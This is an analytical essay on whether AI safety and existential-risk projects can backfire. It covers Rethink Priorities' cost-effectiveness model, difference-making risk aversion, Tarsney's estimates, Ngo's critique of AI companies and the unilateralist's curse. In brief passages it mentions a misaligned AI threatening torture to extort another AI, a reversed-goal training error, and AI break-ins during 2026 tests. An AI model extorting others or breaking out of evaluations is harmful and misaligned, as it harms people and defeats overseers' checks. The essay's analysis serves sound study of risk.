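Alignment research that almost succeeds could be worse than none. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips is indifferent to happiness and misery, but one that developers have tried to align with human values has some concept of suffering, and may fill the universe with conscious beings because people value conscious life. If its values are almost right but not quite, the result could be terrible. It might keep people alive but ignore their pain, or a programming error might reverse its goal so that it maximises what it should minimise. Researchers training GPT-2 once made a sign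 error of this kind and rewarded the text that people rated worst. A hostile AI could also threaten to torture people to extort something from an AI that cares about them, whereas the threat would be useless against a paperclip maximiser.

Suppose an indifferent AI is worth 0, full success is worth 1 and a near miss is worth −1. Research that turns some indifferent outcomes into either full successes or near misses does good as long as fewer than half of them become near misses. If a near miss is worth −10 instead, because its suffering is so intense or because suffering matters more, the limit falls to one in eleven.

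One reply is that these figures use the wrong baseline. Developers will try to give AI something like human values whether or not anyone does careful safety research, so carelessness would produce near misses rather than indifferent AI. Better research would then move AI from near misses towards success, and the argument would count in favour of that research. An indifferent AI may not be harmless either, if it creates conscious digital workers.

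Another reply is that developers can avoid the worst near misses. They could build AI systems for limited tasks rather than to pursue human values as a whole, and test for reversed goals before release. The burden of these precautions is small compared with the harm they could prevent, and research on reversed goals is useful on nearly any moral view. But research on limited systems may later help someone build a broader one. It is therefore better to judge projects one at a time than to treat alignment research as all good or all bad.

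The near-miss argument is a good reason to take particular precautions, but a weak objection to alignment research in general. It assumes that careless development would produce AI indifferent to human values. Nobody can rule this out, but companies already train their models on human judgements, so even careless development may produce AI that partly reflects those values.

### Facts and values

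Some of these disputes are about facts. Evidence could in principle show how likely a long miserable future is, whether digital workers would be conscious, whether another civilisation would replace ours and what careless AI development would produce. How much happiness it takes to make up for a given amount of suffering is a question of value. If happy and miserable futures would be equally large, survival has positive expected value when

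odds of a happy future to a miserable one > units of happiness needed to offset one unit of suffering

On Pettigrew's figures, the odds of a good future rather than a bad one are 100 to 1. Someone who thinks that suffering counts ten times as much as happiness should therefore favour survival unless they think the odds are below 10 to 1. Someone who thinks that suffering counts a thousand times as much would oppose survival unless they thought the odds were above 1,000 to 1.

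Attitudes to risk are harder to classify. Buchak regards them as judgements about how to pursue one's goals under uncertainty, so two people could agree on the probability and value of every outcome and still rank Pettigrew's charities differently.

There may also be reasons to want humanity to continue that don't depend on any such total. In *A good exit*, Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the species will come from the particular attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects that impartial reasons will eventually favour hastening the end, which would leave those generations with a difficult and possibly tragic conflict.

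## Rethink Priorities' model, in which projects can backfire

In 2023 Rethink Priorities released a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, a public web tool that compares projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk. The chance that a project does harm is one of the model's inputs, and in some simulations a project meant to prevent a catastrophe causes one.

### What happens in one trial

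For each input, such as the yearly risk of extinction, users of the tool choose a range and say how likely the different parts of it are. In one run of the model, the program carries out 150,000 trials, drawing a random value for every input in each trial, and then averages the results.

Further random draws determine the project's effect. A project to reduce existential risk may do nothing, lower the risk for a few decades, or accidentally raise it. The program then determines whether a catastrophe happens. In most trials, the project makes no difference to whether humanity survives. In a few, humanity survives only because of the project, and the program credits it with all the human life that follows. In others, the project causes human extinction, and the program counts all the lost life against it. The program reports the average result as disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) averted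 per $1,000. One DALY is the loss of one year of healthy life.

A simpler model would discount the project's value by its chance of failing, so a 30% chance would cut the value by 30%. That gives the right average but doesn't show how often the money achieves nothing or does damage, which some donors also care about.

By default the model covers only the next thousand years and limits the population to what Earth can support. Users can extend it to a future in which people settle other stars, but they can't make that future a bad one, because the model assumes that future people will be as well off as people today. The model therefore allows for projects that do harm by making extinction more likely, but not for Pettigrew's worry that preventing extinction could itself do harm.

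### The default AI project

One of the tool's ready-made examples is a "megaproject" costing at least $8 billion to prevent a catastrophe from misaligned AI. A user who copied out its default settings gave them as follows:

- The project has a 97.3% chance of having no effect.
- If it has an effect, there is a 70% chance that it lowers the risk and a 30% chance that it raises it.
- An increase in risk is 30% as large as the reduction would have been.

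In its overview of the model, Rethink Priorities says that AI projects have a "nontrivial chance" of raising the risk by default, but it gives no figure for that chance.

With these settings, the expected effect as a share of full success is

0.027 × (0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3) = 1.65%

An analyst who assumed that any effect would be good would get 2.7%. Allowing for harm therefore lowers the project's estimated value by about two-fifths. About a quarter of that loss comes from the damage done, and the rest comes from the cases where the project fails to help.

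If a backfire does h times as much harm as a success does good, the project breaks even when its chance of helping, given that it has an effect, is h / (1 + h).

| Size of harm relative to help, h | Break-even chance of helping | Expected effect if the chance is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 23% | +1.65% |
| 1 | 50% | +1.08% |
| 3 | 75% | −0.54% |
| 10 | 91% | −6.21% |

The 97.3% chance of having no effect doesn't appear in the break-even formula. A high chance of no effect can make a project a poor use of money, but it can't make the project harmful in expectation. Whether the expected value is positive or negative depends only on how often the project helps when it has an effect, and on how large the harm is compared with the help.

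The default for h seems optimistic, because a backfire can be as large as a success. In the invented figures for the safety-motivated AI companies, the best case lowered the risk of catastrophe by 3.5 percentage points and the worst raised it by 4.3. The default may suit a project whose worst result is a little wasted time.

### Why the average changes sign

When Rethink Priorities allowed for a long future, the average value of reducing existential risk was positive in some runs and negative in others, even though every run used the same inputs and 150,000 trials. The average stabilised only after billions of trials.

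Two features of the model together cause this. First, a project changes the outcome in very few trials. If a small project has a one in 100,000 chance of changing whether humanity survives, it does so in an average of 1.5 trials per run, and in more than a fifth of runs it never does.

The trials that do matter also differ enormously in size. In the model, people spread through space at a constant speed in every direction, so the number of inhabited star systems grows with the cube of time and the total amount of life lived grows with the fourth power. If settlement lasts ten times as long, the future contains roughly 10,000 times as much life. One trial with an exceptionally long future can therefore outweigh all the others and determine whether the average for the whole run is positive or negative.

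With the default AI settings, about one decisive trial in nine would be a backfire. A backfire raises risk by only 30% as much as a success lowers it, so backfires cause extinction less often than successes prevent it (in a ratio of 0.09 to 0.7), though each extinction is just as bad. If a single trial dominates every run, about one run in nine would show the project doing harm.

For fixed inputs, the sign follows from simple arithmetic, so these swings are not sign uncertainty. One commenter suggested calculating the effect on the chance of extinction by hand and using the simulation only for the value of survival. Multiplying the two results would give a stable answer, but it would be correct only if the chance of backfire is independent of the size of the future.

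### When backfire and a large future go together

The model makes the same assumption, because it draws each input independently. Rethink Priorities warns that if projects were more likely to backfire in worlds where people would settle space quickly, the value of reducing existential risk might be "massively negative".

Suppose a project is certain to have an effect, harm and help are equally large, and the chance of helping averages 70% across possible worlds. The future has size 1 in 99 worlds out of 100 and size 10,000 in the remaining one. If the chance of helping is 40% in the large world, it must be 70.3% in the others to keep the average at 70%.

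| World | Probability | Size of future | Contribution if the chance of helping is 70% everywhere | Contribution if the chance is 40% in the large world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 1 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Large future | 1% | 10,000 | +40.0 | −20.0 |
| Total | | | +40.4 | −19.6 |

The project helps in seven cases out of ten and still does a great deal of expected harm. Its expected value depends almost entirely on the chance of helping in the large world, and changes sign when that chance is just under 50%. An expert who says that a project has a 70% chance of helping is mostly describing worlds that hardly affect the result.

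With the milder default, in which harm is 30% as large as help, a 40% chance of helping in the large world would not reverse the sign. That chance would have to fall to about 23%. The danger is also much smaller over a thousand years on Earth, since futures of that length can't differ in size by a factor of 10,000.

Backfire and a large future might be correlated. If rapid settlement of space depends on advanced AI, the largest futures are in worlds where AI progresses fastest, and in those worlds safety research might also do the most to speed up a race. But safety research might also be unusually helpful in such worlds, because they have the most capable AI to control. Rethink Priorities doesn't claim that any particular correlation exists and thinks that, until somebody proposes one, independence may be the best available assumption. That seems reasonable, but relying on this assumption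 makes the model's positive results for the long-term future rather fragile.

### Aversion to making no difference

People with difference-making risk aversion give extra weight to the chance that their own action achieves nothing or makes things worse, so they may turn down a gamble with a positive expected value. Laura Duffy, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, applied this kind of risk aversion to several kinds of charity in *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (2023).

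Someone who is averse to making no difference will care less about preventing extinction, because the typical donation to prevent it changes nothing. This aversion differs from wanting mainly to avoid the worst states of the world, which usually makes a person care more about preventing extinction, since extinction is one of those states.

Duffy and her colleague Hayley Clatterbuck adapted Buchak's risk-weighted rule to this attitude. They rank the differences a donation might make from worst to best, rather than ranking possible states of the world, and give extra weight to the worst differences. For the default AI project, with the weighting R(x) = x^1.5 that suited Sheila the birdwatcher, the result is as follows.

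| Difference made | Size | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the risk | −0.3 | 0.81% | 1.21% |
| None | 0 | 97.3% | 98.53% |
| Lowers the risk | 1 | 1.89% | 0.26% |

The project is now worth 0.26% − 0.3 × 1.21%, or about −0.1% of full success, so doing nothing is better. Its value turns negative once the exponent passes about 1.43. Duffy describes such attitudes using a choice between saving 10 people for certain and a chance of saving 1,000. A donor who maximises expected value takes the gamble if the chance is above 1%, while a donor with an exponent of 1.43 needs a chance of about 4%.

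This example counts any reduction in risk as a benefit. Duffy's version counts a benefit only if the project averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, so success is even rarer and gets an even smaller weight. She also tests weighted linear utility, a rule that gives larger harms more weight.

Duffy models ambiguity aversion, a reluctance to rely on probabilities that are themselves very uncertain, by producing many estimates of how much a project changes the risk and giving extra weight to the worst of them. Here, a reduction in risk counts even if no catastrophe was coming. For the default AI project, there are initially three estimates of harm for every seven of benefit. Because the harm is 30% as large as the benefit, the project's value turns negative only when the estimates of harm together get more than 3.3 times the weight of the estimates of benefit, which is nearly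 eight times the initial ratio. For a project with a 55% chance of helping and harms half as large as the benefits, raising the ratio to about two and a half times its initial value would be enough.

### A risky project and a conservative one

Duffy compared two hypothetical projects to reduce existential risk, one risky and one conservative. The risky project has a larger expected benefit, but it is less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire. She assessed both projects twice, assuming first that their effects last 100 to 1,000 years and then that they last 10,000 to 100,000 years.

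The table gives her results, in orders of magnitude, for $1,000 of spending. A score of 3 means a value of at least 1,000 units, and −3 means worse than −1,000. The units can differ between columns, so scores are best compared within a column. "Moderate" aversion to making no difference corresponds to needing a 5% chance of saving 1,000 people.

| Project | Expected value | Moderate difference-making risk aversion | Lower ambiguity aversion | Higher ambiguity aversion |
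|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, long-lasting effects | 5 | −5 | 3 | −5 |
| Conservative, long-lasting effects | 4 | −3 | 4 | 4 |
| Risky, shorter effects | 3 | −3 | 1 | −3 |
| Conservative, shorter effects | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Campaigns for cage-free hens | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Against Malaria Foundation (bed nets) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even slight difference-making risk aversion makes the risky project worse than doing nothing. The conservative project is still better than doing nothing at a low level of this aversion, but not at a moderate one. Donors who need a 3% chance of saving 1,000 people would reject both. Under ambiguity aversion, the risky project's value turns negative at the higher of the two levels in the table, while the conservative project keeps nearly all its value.

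A longer future makes the risky project's expected value about a hundred times larger, but it also makes the risk-averse result about a hundred times worse, because the harm from a backfire grows along with the benefit from a success. Pointing to the number of future lives at stake will therefore not reassure donors who worry about backfire.

### The effect of direction alone

A companion report from Rethink Priorities, also by Duffy, lets readers separate the chance that a project has an effect from the chance that the effect is good. Its estimates count only people alive in the next 120 to 180 years. The report describes twelve scenarios for a $100 million project to reduce existential risk. In the three shown here, a success lowers the risk by 1 to 10 basis points per $1 billion spent (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). The risk-weighted values are approximate conversions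 from the logarithms in the report.

| | Scenario 2 | Scenario 5 | Scenario 6 | Bed nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of any effect | 20% | 90% | 90% | – |
| Chance that an effect is good | 55% | 55% | 90% | – |
| Size of harm relative to help | 0.1 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.6 | – |
| Expected DALYs averted per $1,000 | 47 | 200 | 374 | 19 |
| Value with low difference-making risk aversion | −16 | −63 | about 0 | 20 |
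| Value with lower ambiguity aversion | 8 | 130 | 320 | 20 |
| Value with higher ambiguity aversion | −25 | 40 | 250 | 16 |

Scenarios 5 and 6 differ only in the chance that an effect is good. Raising it from 55% to 90% nearly doubles the expected value. Under difference-making risk aversion, the same change moves the project from clearly worse than nothing to roughly neutral.

Scenario 5 is better than scenario 2 in expectation, but worse under difference-making risk aversion, because a project that is more likely to have an effect is also more likely to do harm. For a donor with this attitude, raising a project's chance of having an effect can make it worse if the effect is no more likely to be good.

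However, a reliable project can still do badly, even under a mild form of difference-making risk aversion. In another scenario with the same odds as scenario 6, success removes 5 to 15 basis points per $1 billion. That project falls to about −16 under the same rule, but stays clearly positive under weighted linear utility.

All twelve scenarios have a positive expected value, as Duffy acknowledges, because harms in the model never exceed the corresponding benefits and projects are more likely to help than to backfire. For the expected value to be negative, harms would need to average more than 1.22 times the benefits with a 55% chance of helping, and more than nine times with a 90% chance. The report therefore shows how risk aversion affects projects that are assumed to be good on average, but it can't show how many real projects are.

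### Large reductions and cautious donors

In a talk entitled *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, Clatterbuck (2024) concludes from these scenarios that a project that removes a very large amount of risk per dollar can be worthwhile despite a fair chance of backfiring, but that for more realistic projects the chance and consequences of backfire are extremely important. She says that researchers usually expect an effective project to remove between 0.1 and 10 basis points of risk per $1 billion.

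This is right when projects are ranked by expected value. Duffy's most extreme unreliable scenario has the same odds as scenario 2 but removes 500 to 1,000 basis points of risk per $1 billion. Its expected value is about 330 times that of bed nets, so it would still rank far ahead if backfire halved that value. Scenario 2 is only about two and a half times as good as bed nets, so it could lose much less of its value before falling behind them. But a large expected value does not protect a project from a low score under difference-making risk aversion. At the low level of aversion that gave scenario 2 a score of −16, the extreme scenario scores about −3,000.

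Clatterbuck also offers some speculative examples. Protective equipment and air filters would have little chance of making a pandemic worse, and they would be useful even if no extreme pandemic came. Technology for producing vaccines quickly might also help someone engineer a virus. Searching for or creating dangerous viruses has perhaps the largest possible benefit of the three and by far the largest potential for harm. In AI, she suggests that governance work and evaluations are fairly safe, a pause is somewhat riskier, and developing new abilities for AI agents is riskier still. The break-ins during AI tests in 2026 are evidence against treating evaluations as safe in general.

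### Whether donors should be averse to making no difference

A strong objection to difference-making risk aversion is that the people a donor wants to help have no reason to care who helped them. Suppose that 1,000 donors each choose between saving 10 people for certain and a 2% chance of saving 1,000, and that the gambles are independent. If the donors are so averse to making no difference that they would only gamble on a chance of at least 3%, they all choose the certain option and together save 10,000 people. If they all gambled instead, they would save 20,000 on average, with a chance of under 1% of saving fewer than 10,000.

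The objection is weaker for existential risk, because the projects are not independent gambles. There is only one future, and a shared mistake about AI could make many projects backfire together, so nobody can count on successes elsewhere to make up for the harm. But then the reason for caution is the danger to the world rather than the donor's wish to have made a difference, and it would be better to model that danger directly.

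Clatterbuck said after the project that she had become less attracted to difference-making risk aversion and more averse to ambiguity. She had realised that the high value of some existential risk work depended heavily on whether the chance of success was one in 100,000, one in a million or one in a billion, and she had no information to distinguish these. The same problem affects the chance of backfire. If nobody can say whether the default AI project's chance of helping is 20% or 70%, nobody can say whether it is above or below the 23% needed to break even.

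### Placeholder numbers and missing harms

The developers had hoped to supply authoritative defaults, but they couldn't agree on the values and now tell users to put very little trust in them. One critic replied that many users would rely on the defaults anyway. Relying on them matters more for the direction of an effect than for most inputs. A user with no view about whether an AI project would help will probably keep the default of 70%, and the result will be positive without anyone having argued that it should be.

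Some critics also found the AI defaults too pessimistic. One thought that more than $8 billion ought to buy better than a 3% chance of success. A developer answered that money alone may not solve the technical problem, and that getting others to adopt a solution would be hard too. But he accepted that the project's chance of having an effect might need to be higher, and the chance of that effect being good lower, because spending a few billion dollars is likely to change things considerably, even if not in the way intended.

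Suppose that the chance of an effect is 10% and the chance that it is good is 55%. The expected effect rises from 1.65% to 4.15% of full success, but the chance of making things worse also rises, from 0.8% to 4.5%. An expected-value maximiser would prefer the new settings, while a donor who is averse to doing harm might well prefer the old ones. A commenter on *Rethink Priorities Cross Cause Cost Effectiveness Model* observed that the megaproject seems more likely to fail than a small AI project, but that a failure is equally likely to backfire in both cases. There is no obvious reason why it should be. A small grant might fund a few researchers, while billions of dollars could start the kind of competition that critics blame on the safety-motivated AI companies.

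The model also leaves out several ways of doing harm. It treats a backfire as an increase in the risk the project was meant to reduce, so a project that lowers the risk from AI but raises the risk of war would look like a pure success. Harms follow the same distribution as benefits, scaled up or down, which makes it hard to represent a project that usually helps a little and very rarely does enormous damage. One of the developers agreed that separate settings would be more realistic, but the team had chosen to keep the tool simpler.

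Rethink Priorities acknowledges that the model does not cover work on institutions or on widening moral concern. It also acknowledges that the model cannot represent doubts about whether it includes the right inputs, so the results will fall within too narrow a range. It warns that where people are truly ignorant, choosing any probability distribution may give false confidence that the ignorance has been dealt with. Rethink Priorities considers the tool inadequate for definitive comparisons between causes.

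Comparisons between causes may also be skewed because the chance of harm gets closer attention in some areas than others. Duffy assumes that the downside risks of giving to global health or animal charities are small. A commenter on her report objected that people whose lives are saved will eat farmed animals, and estimated that the resulting suffering reduces the value of leading health charities by about 9%, though the true figure could be higher or lower. If Duffy had given bed nets their own uncertain chance of doing harm, their results in her tables might have looked less steady.

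Rethink Priorities has since started a fund that spreads donations across causes. *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross Cause Fund* criticises donors who allocate money based on a rough picture of a whole cause area, because projects within an area differ greatly in their "risks of having no effect or causing harm". It recommends diversification, partly because every model is imperfect. Spreading money over many projects makes it less likely that all of it does harm, if the projects don't share a flaw. But diversification doesn't improve any project's expected effect, so funding a project that does harm on average still reduces the good a donor can expect to do.

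## Why estimates usually assume a positive sign

Users of Rethink Priorities' model have to specify how likely a project is to do harm. Three other well-known estimates of the value of reducing existential risk and one widely used scoring system don't include that probability, and all four give positive results.

### Four positive figures

Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would yield about 10,000 years of healthy life. The alternative is work on existential risk, such as research on pandemics from new pathogens. Tarsney wants to know whether this is worth more even though its effect may fade over time. In simplified form, he values it as

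p × (sum over future years of the value of civilisation in that year × e^(−rt))

Here p is the change in the probability that civilisation still exists in a thousand years, t is the number of years after that date, and r is the yearly rate of events that would cancel the effect. For example, a later war might destroy the civilisation that the grant saved, or a new intelligent species might replace one that had died out.

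Tarsney assumes that survival is better than extinction, so everything after p is positive and the result has the same sign as p. In a footnote, he notes that p is the difference between two probabilities and "can therefore be negative". He adds that an agent will consider the grant as a way to ensure survival only if she judges p to be above zero.

He then estimates p. If all of humanity worked on nothing but survival for the next thousand years, he thinks, it could change the odds by at least one percentage point, which he calls "a very safe lower bound". Five billion workers would put in about 10^16 hours in that time. A million dollars buys about 20,000 of those hours, and their proportional share of the one percentage point is 2 × 10^−14, or 1 in 50 trillion.

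Tarsney deliberately chooses assumptions unfavourable to longtermism, but here he is cautious only about the size of the effect. An unfavourable assumption about its sign would be that the effect is zero or negative. Assuming a positive effect is reasonable for his purpose, which is to find out whether a grant that helps very slightly can still be worth more than spending on public health. The assumption becomes a mistake if someone uses his p to rank actual grants.

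Suppose the million dollars in Tarsney's example paid for one laboratory to spend a year making flu viruses more transmissible. The calculation would give the same p, because it depends only on hours of work. By Lipsitch and Inglesby's low estimate, the laboratory would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a pandemic, which would cancel the benefit if one such pandemic in 5 billion ended civilisation. With Fouchier's far lower estimate of accident risk, about one in 1,500 would have to end civilisation. Tarsney thinks the true p could be several orders of magnitude higher, and raising it a thousandfold changes these figures to one in 5 million and about two in three. Most pandemic research involves no such experiments and may well be helpful, but the derivation of p doesn't distinguish it from research that does.

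Tarsney compares his figure with two others. Millett and Snyder-Beattie, in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, put the risk of extinction from biotechnology this century at between 1.6 in a million and 2 in 100, and estimate that spending $250 billion could reduce that risk by at least 1% of its value. They count accidents in dangerous virus research as one source of the risk, but this estimate has no term for spending that increases the risk. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated in 2017 that $100 billion could lower the total risk of extinction by one percentage point.

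| Estimate | Risk removed by $1 million | Can the result be negative? |
|---|---|---|
| Tarsney | 1 in 50 trillion | Yes in the formula, but not with the value he chose |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | 1 in 16 trillion to 1 in 1.25 billion | No, the reduction is "at least 1%" |
| Todd | 1 in 10 million | No, the estimate is of a reduction |
| 80,000 Hours' solvability scale | – | No, the lowest entry is "0.01% of the problem solved" |

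The three estimates of risk differ by a factor of up to five million. All three describe what people could achieve if they spent the money well. The expected effect of a real grant also depends on the cases where people spend it badly.

### Logarithms, products and discounts

The 80,000 Hours scores are logarithms, so analysts can add them instead of multiplying the underlying factors. If one point stands for a factor of ten, a project that solves 1% of a problem scores one point more than a project that solves 0.1%. A project that solves nothing would score minus infinity, and a harmful project can't have a score because negative numbers have no ordinary logarithm. Duffy's results in the previous section avoid this by recording the sign separately, but analysts can't combine those scores by adding them and have to go back to the original numbers.

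A related problem is that multiplying positive factors always gives a positive estimate, however uncertain the factors are. Analysts often describe an uncertain factor with a log-normal distribution, which suits quantities that could be ten times larger or smaller than the best guess but excludes negative values. If every factor has such a distribution, even a million simulated trials will show no harm. The choice of distribution guarantees this result, so it isn't evidence that the project is safe.

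Many analysts also multiply the benefit by the chance of success, which treats every failure as worth zero. Tarsney's e^(−rt) is a discount of this kind. If cancelling events happen once in a thousand years on average, 37% of the expected effect is left after a thousand years and 0.7% after five thousand. The effect shrinks towards zero but never turns into harm. Tarsney also assumes that the grant doesn't affect how often cancelling events occur, so in the model the grant can't cause a later catastrophe.

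Dividing a large total into small grants can hide harm too. The philosophers Côté and Steuwer argue that effective altruists' methods for assessing charities rely on the assumption that benefits and harms vary continuously with a project's scale, which is false in many contexts. In estimating p, Tarsney assumes that each hour of work contributes equally, and he argues that early hours probably contribute more than the average. But early work doesn't always contribute more. If the first money spent on asteroid deflection builds the technology and later money pays for international control of it, the finished programme might make the world safer even though the first million dollars made it more dangerous.

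### Which projects people assess, and what they can observe

What Tarsney's footnote describes is common well beyond his paper. People rarely estimate a project's value unless they already think it would help, so somebody has usually judged the sign informally before anyone builds a model. Suppose half of 100 proposed projects are harmful and the people who select them judge correctly 70% of the time. They pass 35 good projects and 15 harmful ones to the analysts. If the analysts assume that all 50 are helpful, they will be wrong about 30% of them.

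Experience does little to correct such mistakes. If a grant changes the chance of extinction by 1 in 10 million, people will almost certainly observe the same outcome whether it helped or harmed. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, says in the discussion of *What just happened?* that the effects of acting are easier to observe than those of not acting, which biases retrospective assessments towards action.

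People get rewarded for work that others can see. Jan Kulveit says in the same discussion that in early 2023 his Prague research group, Alignment of Complex Systems, found several easy ways to make language models more capable. The group thought that publishing them would speed up AI, so it worked on theory instead. It got almost no credit for this and struggled for some time to keep staff and raise money, though it is now growing. Kulveit thinks that if the group had published, it might have grown and its members might have become richer and better known. A field that rewards people this way will tend to hear more from those who believe that acting was right.

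### Ngo's diagnosis

Ngo calls the tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals *pessimization*. *What just happened?*, his history of the AI companies, gives examples and offers an explanation of how sincere people misjudged the sign of their work. They justified it by its marginal impact, meaning the difference it would make given what everyone else was going to do. Many accounts of what others will do are plausible, so people can nearly always find one in which the work they already wanted to do is helpful. Aims such as "preventing overhangs" or "buying more time for alignment work later" make this even easier than an aim like solving a particular technical problem.

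The other half of the explanation, Ngo thinks, is that safety researchers were too afraid of criticising powerful people, and too ready to assume good faith, to challenge one another's arguments. Weak justifications could then build on each other. Theoretical work aimed directly at the alignment problem was safety research. RLHF counted as safety research because it was supposed to make more of that work possible, and building larger models counted because it would help with RLHF. Each step sounded reasonable, but few people checked whether building larger models still had much to do with the alignment problem.

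One commenter says people often commit "a kind of accounting fraud" by treating their good effects, but not their bad ones, as things that would not have happened without them. Suppose a project does 10 units of good and 12 of harm, and there is an even chance that each would have happened anyway. Halving both to allow for this gives the project a value of 5 − 6, or −1, but halving only the harm gives 10 − 6, or +4.

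Ngo compares arguments about marginal impact to those of an investor who agrees that the market is in a bubble but promises to sell just before it bursts. He recommends that people choose as if they were deciding for a much wider group, partly because others will copy them. He also wants them to say publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, and to admit when those beliefs turn out to be false. In the comments, he adds that by default he would treat any appeal to a very hard-to-evaluate counterfactual as rationalisation, unless the person making it has shown a lot of integrity, for instance by criticising an employer.

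In the most substantial reply, Marks says that he follows roughly the same policy as Christiano and Leike, and that he should change what he does if they made things worse. But he thinks Ngo assumes that the benefits of their work were close to zero. Marks points out that today's AI systems could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't, that people can read a rough record of many systems' reasoning, and that the systems are of some use for tasks whose results nobody can check automatically, all of which could have gone worse. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than people expected, but attributes most of this to luck. He declines to weigh the benefits against the costs because that would require counterfactuals that he doesn't trust anyone to evaluate.

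Another commenter argues that "pessimising" a goal should mean leaving it worse off than if people had done nothing, whereas Ngo sometimes seems to compare what they did with the best they could have done. By that standard, effective altruists have pessimised animal welfare just by spending some of their time on other causes. The commenter also thinks Ngo's rule about counterfactuals would demand too much conformity and rule out too many good strategies.

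Ngo's diagnosis is a good reason to give less weight to what people with a stake in a project say about its sign, but it does not show that the sign is negative. Suppose a project is equally likely to be good or harmful, and its staff would call it good 95% of the time if it were good and 80% of the time if it were harmful. Hearing them call it good should raise an outsider's confidence that it is good only from 50% to 54%, because their motives make their testimony nearly uninformative. His proposed rule also applies to critics. The claim that AI would have arrived years later without OpenAI is a counterfactual and very hard to evaluate, and people who have staked their reputations on it also have a motive to defend it.

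### The other heavy tail

Leaving out harm matters most if harm can be extremely large. Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020) argue in *Counterproductive Altruism* that it can. Much of effective altruism's appeal rests on the idea that the best projects do orders of magnitude more good than average ones, so a small number account for much of all the good done (a heavy-tailed distribution). Kokotajlo and Oprea argue that the reasons for expecting a heavy tail of very good projects also support a heavy tail of very harmful ones.

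If they are right, neither the typical project nor the best one shows the value of a whole class. Suppose that, of 100 projects, 98 do one unit of good each, one does 10,000 units of good, and one does 15,000 units of harm. Ninety-nine are beneficial, but the 100 together do a net 4,902 units of harm. Stopping the worst project would achieve more than carrying out the best one, so looking for harmful projects may be among the most valuable things a donor can fund.

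Three of their arguments use reasons that effective altruists already give. One is that people can point to extraordinary successes. There may also be extraordinary failures, and the safety-motivated AI companies would be one if their critics are right. A few examples of each can show that both are possible, but not how common either is.

Systematic data on many projects are better evidence, but the case they provide for a harmful tail is much weaker, because evaluators mostly measure whether a project achieved its aim and seldom look for damage elsewhere. The data are also less conclusive about the tail's shape than people often suggest. *Collection of existing material on 'impact being heavy-tailed'* (Daniel, 2019) quotes a statistical study which found that log-normal distributions are also a plausible fit for wars, cities, citations and several other supposed examples of power laws, an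 especially heavy-tailed family of distributions. Very large values are less common under a log-normal distribution than under a power law, and negative values are impossible.

The third familiar argument is that there is no efficient market in doing good. A company that makes its customers worse off tends to lose them, but the people who pay for a charity are usually not the people it affects, so a harmful charity can keep raising money for years. I think this is the most convincing of the three, although it explains how harmful projects survive rather than why some would do enormous damage.

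Kokotajlo and Oprea add three arguments. One is that anyone who takes on an important project may crowd out someone who would have done it better, and the loss can be as large as the success would have been. Suppose a goal is worth 1,000 units, and a rival team with a 20% chance of reaching it drops out when a less able team with a 15% chance starts first. The less able team's expected effect is −50 units. If both teams could try independently, the chance of success would rise to 32%, and the less able team's expected effect would be +120 units. Crowding out therefore matters most when only one attempt is possible, as with a single treaty negotiation. The harm from crowding out can't exceed the value of the goal, so this argument doesn't cover projects that create a new danger.

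Their next argument is that a project's effectiveness is usually the product of many independent quantities, and such products tend to have a log-normal distribution. A product of positive numbers is positive, so this supports only a beneficial tail unless one of the quantities can be negative. If one can, the argument supports a harmful tail too, because the other quantities make the harm vary in size as widely as the benefit. For example, whether an AI safety technique helps or harms might depend on how rivals respond, while the size of the effect depends on how many companies adopt it and how powerful their systems are.

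The last argument concerns the burden of proof. Before anyone has studied a project, we should be unsure of its effect by many orders of magnitude in both directions. This uncertainty reflects our limited knowledge and is not evidence of how many very harmful projects exist. If it were symmetric, the expected value would be zero, which is a reason to investigate before spending money but not to expect harm.

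Together, the arguments make it likely that some altruistic projects do enormous harm, but they don't show that such projects are as common as enormous successes. If the harmful projects were a tenth as common, and each did as much harm as a success does good, allowing for them would lower the average value by only about a tenth.

### The unilateralist's curse

Harmful projects may go ahead more often than any one group's judgement would suggest. In a 2016 paper, Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. It arises when several groups could each act alone in a way that affects everyone, such as by publishing the recipe for a dangerous virus. Each group decides for itself whether the act would be good, so a harmful act happens if even one group wrongly judges it to be good.

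Suppose that the act is harmful and that each of ten groups independently has a 10% chance of judging it to be good. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.9^10 = 65%

With 20 groups, the chance is 88%. This can happen even if every group is careful and well informed, because the group that acts is the one whose estimate happens to be the most optimistic. If all the groups relied on the same information and made the same mistakes, the chance would stay at 10%.

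Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest a principle of conformity, under which groups in this position give weight to what the others think. For example, they could talk to each other first, or act only if most agree. If six of the ten groups had to approve, the chance of the harmful act would fall from 65% to about 1 in 7,000. But requiring a majority can block beneficial acts. If each group has only a 40% chance of recognising that an act is beneficial, at least one of the ten will almost certainly go ahead if each is free to act alone, but six or more will approve only 17% of the time.

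The curse also affects scores for neglectedness. Suppose a project is as likely to be good as harmful, and each group that looks at it judges correctly nine times in ten. A group that approves of it can be 90% confident. If it then learns that two other groups independently rejected the project as harmful, its confidence should fall to 10%. A high neglectedness score is right for a project nobody has thought of, but the formula would give the same score to one that several careful groups have rejected, which may be neglected for a good reason.

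### When the usual practice is good enough

The simplest defence of assuming a positive sign is that people who try to do something succeed more often than they achieve the opposite. In a 2019 discussion of Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness", a commenter, Halstead, wrote that similar arguments for doubt would apply to his own interests, yet he would not wander blindly into the road outside his hotel. But people know a lot about roads because they quickly see what happens to anyone who misjudges them. The defence is strong for projects with that kind of feedback, such as handing out bed nets and counting malaria cases, but much weaker for attempts to change the odds of an event that has never happened.

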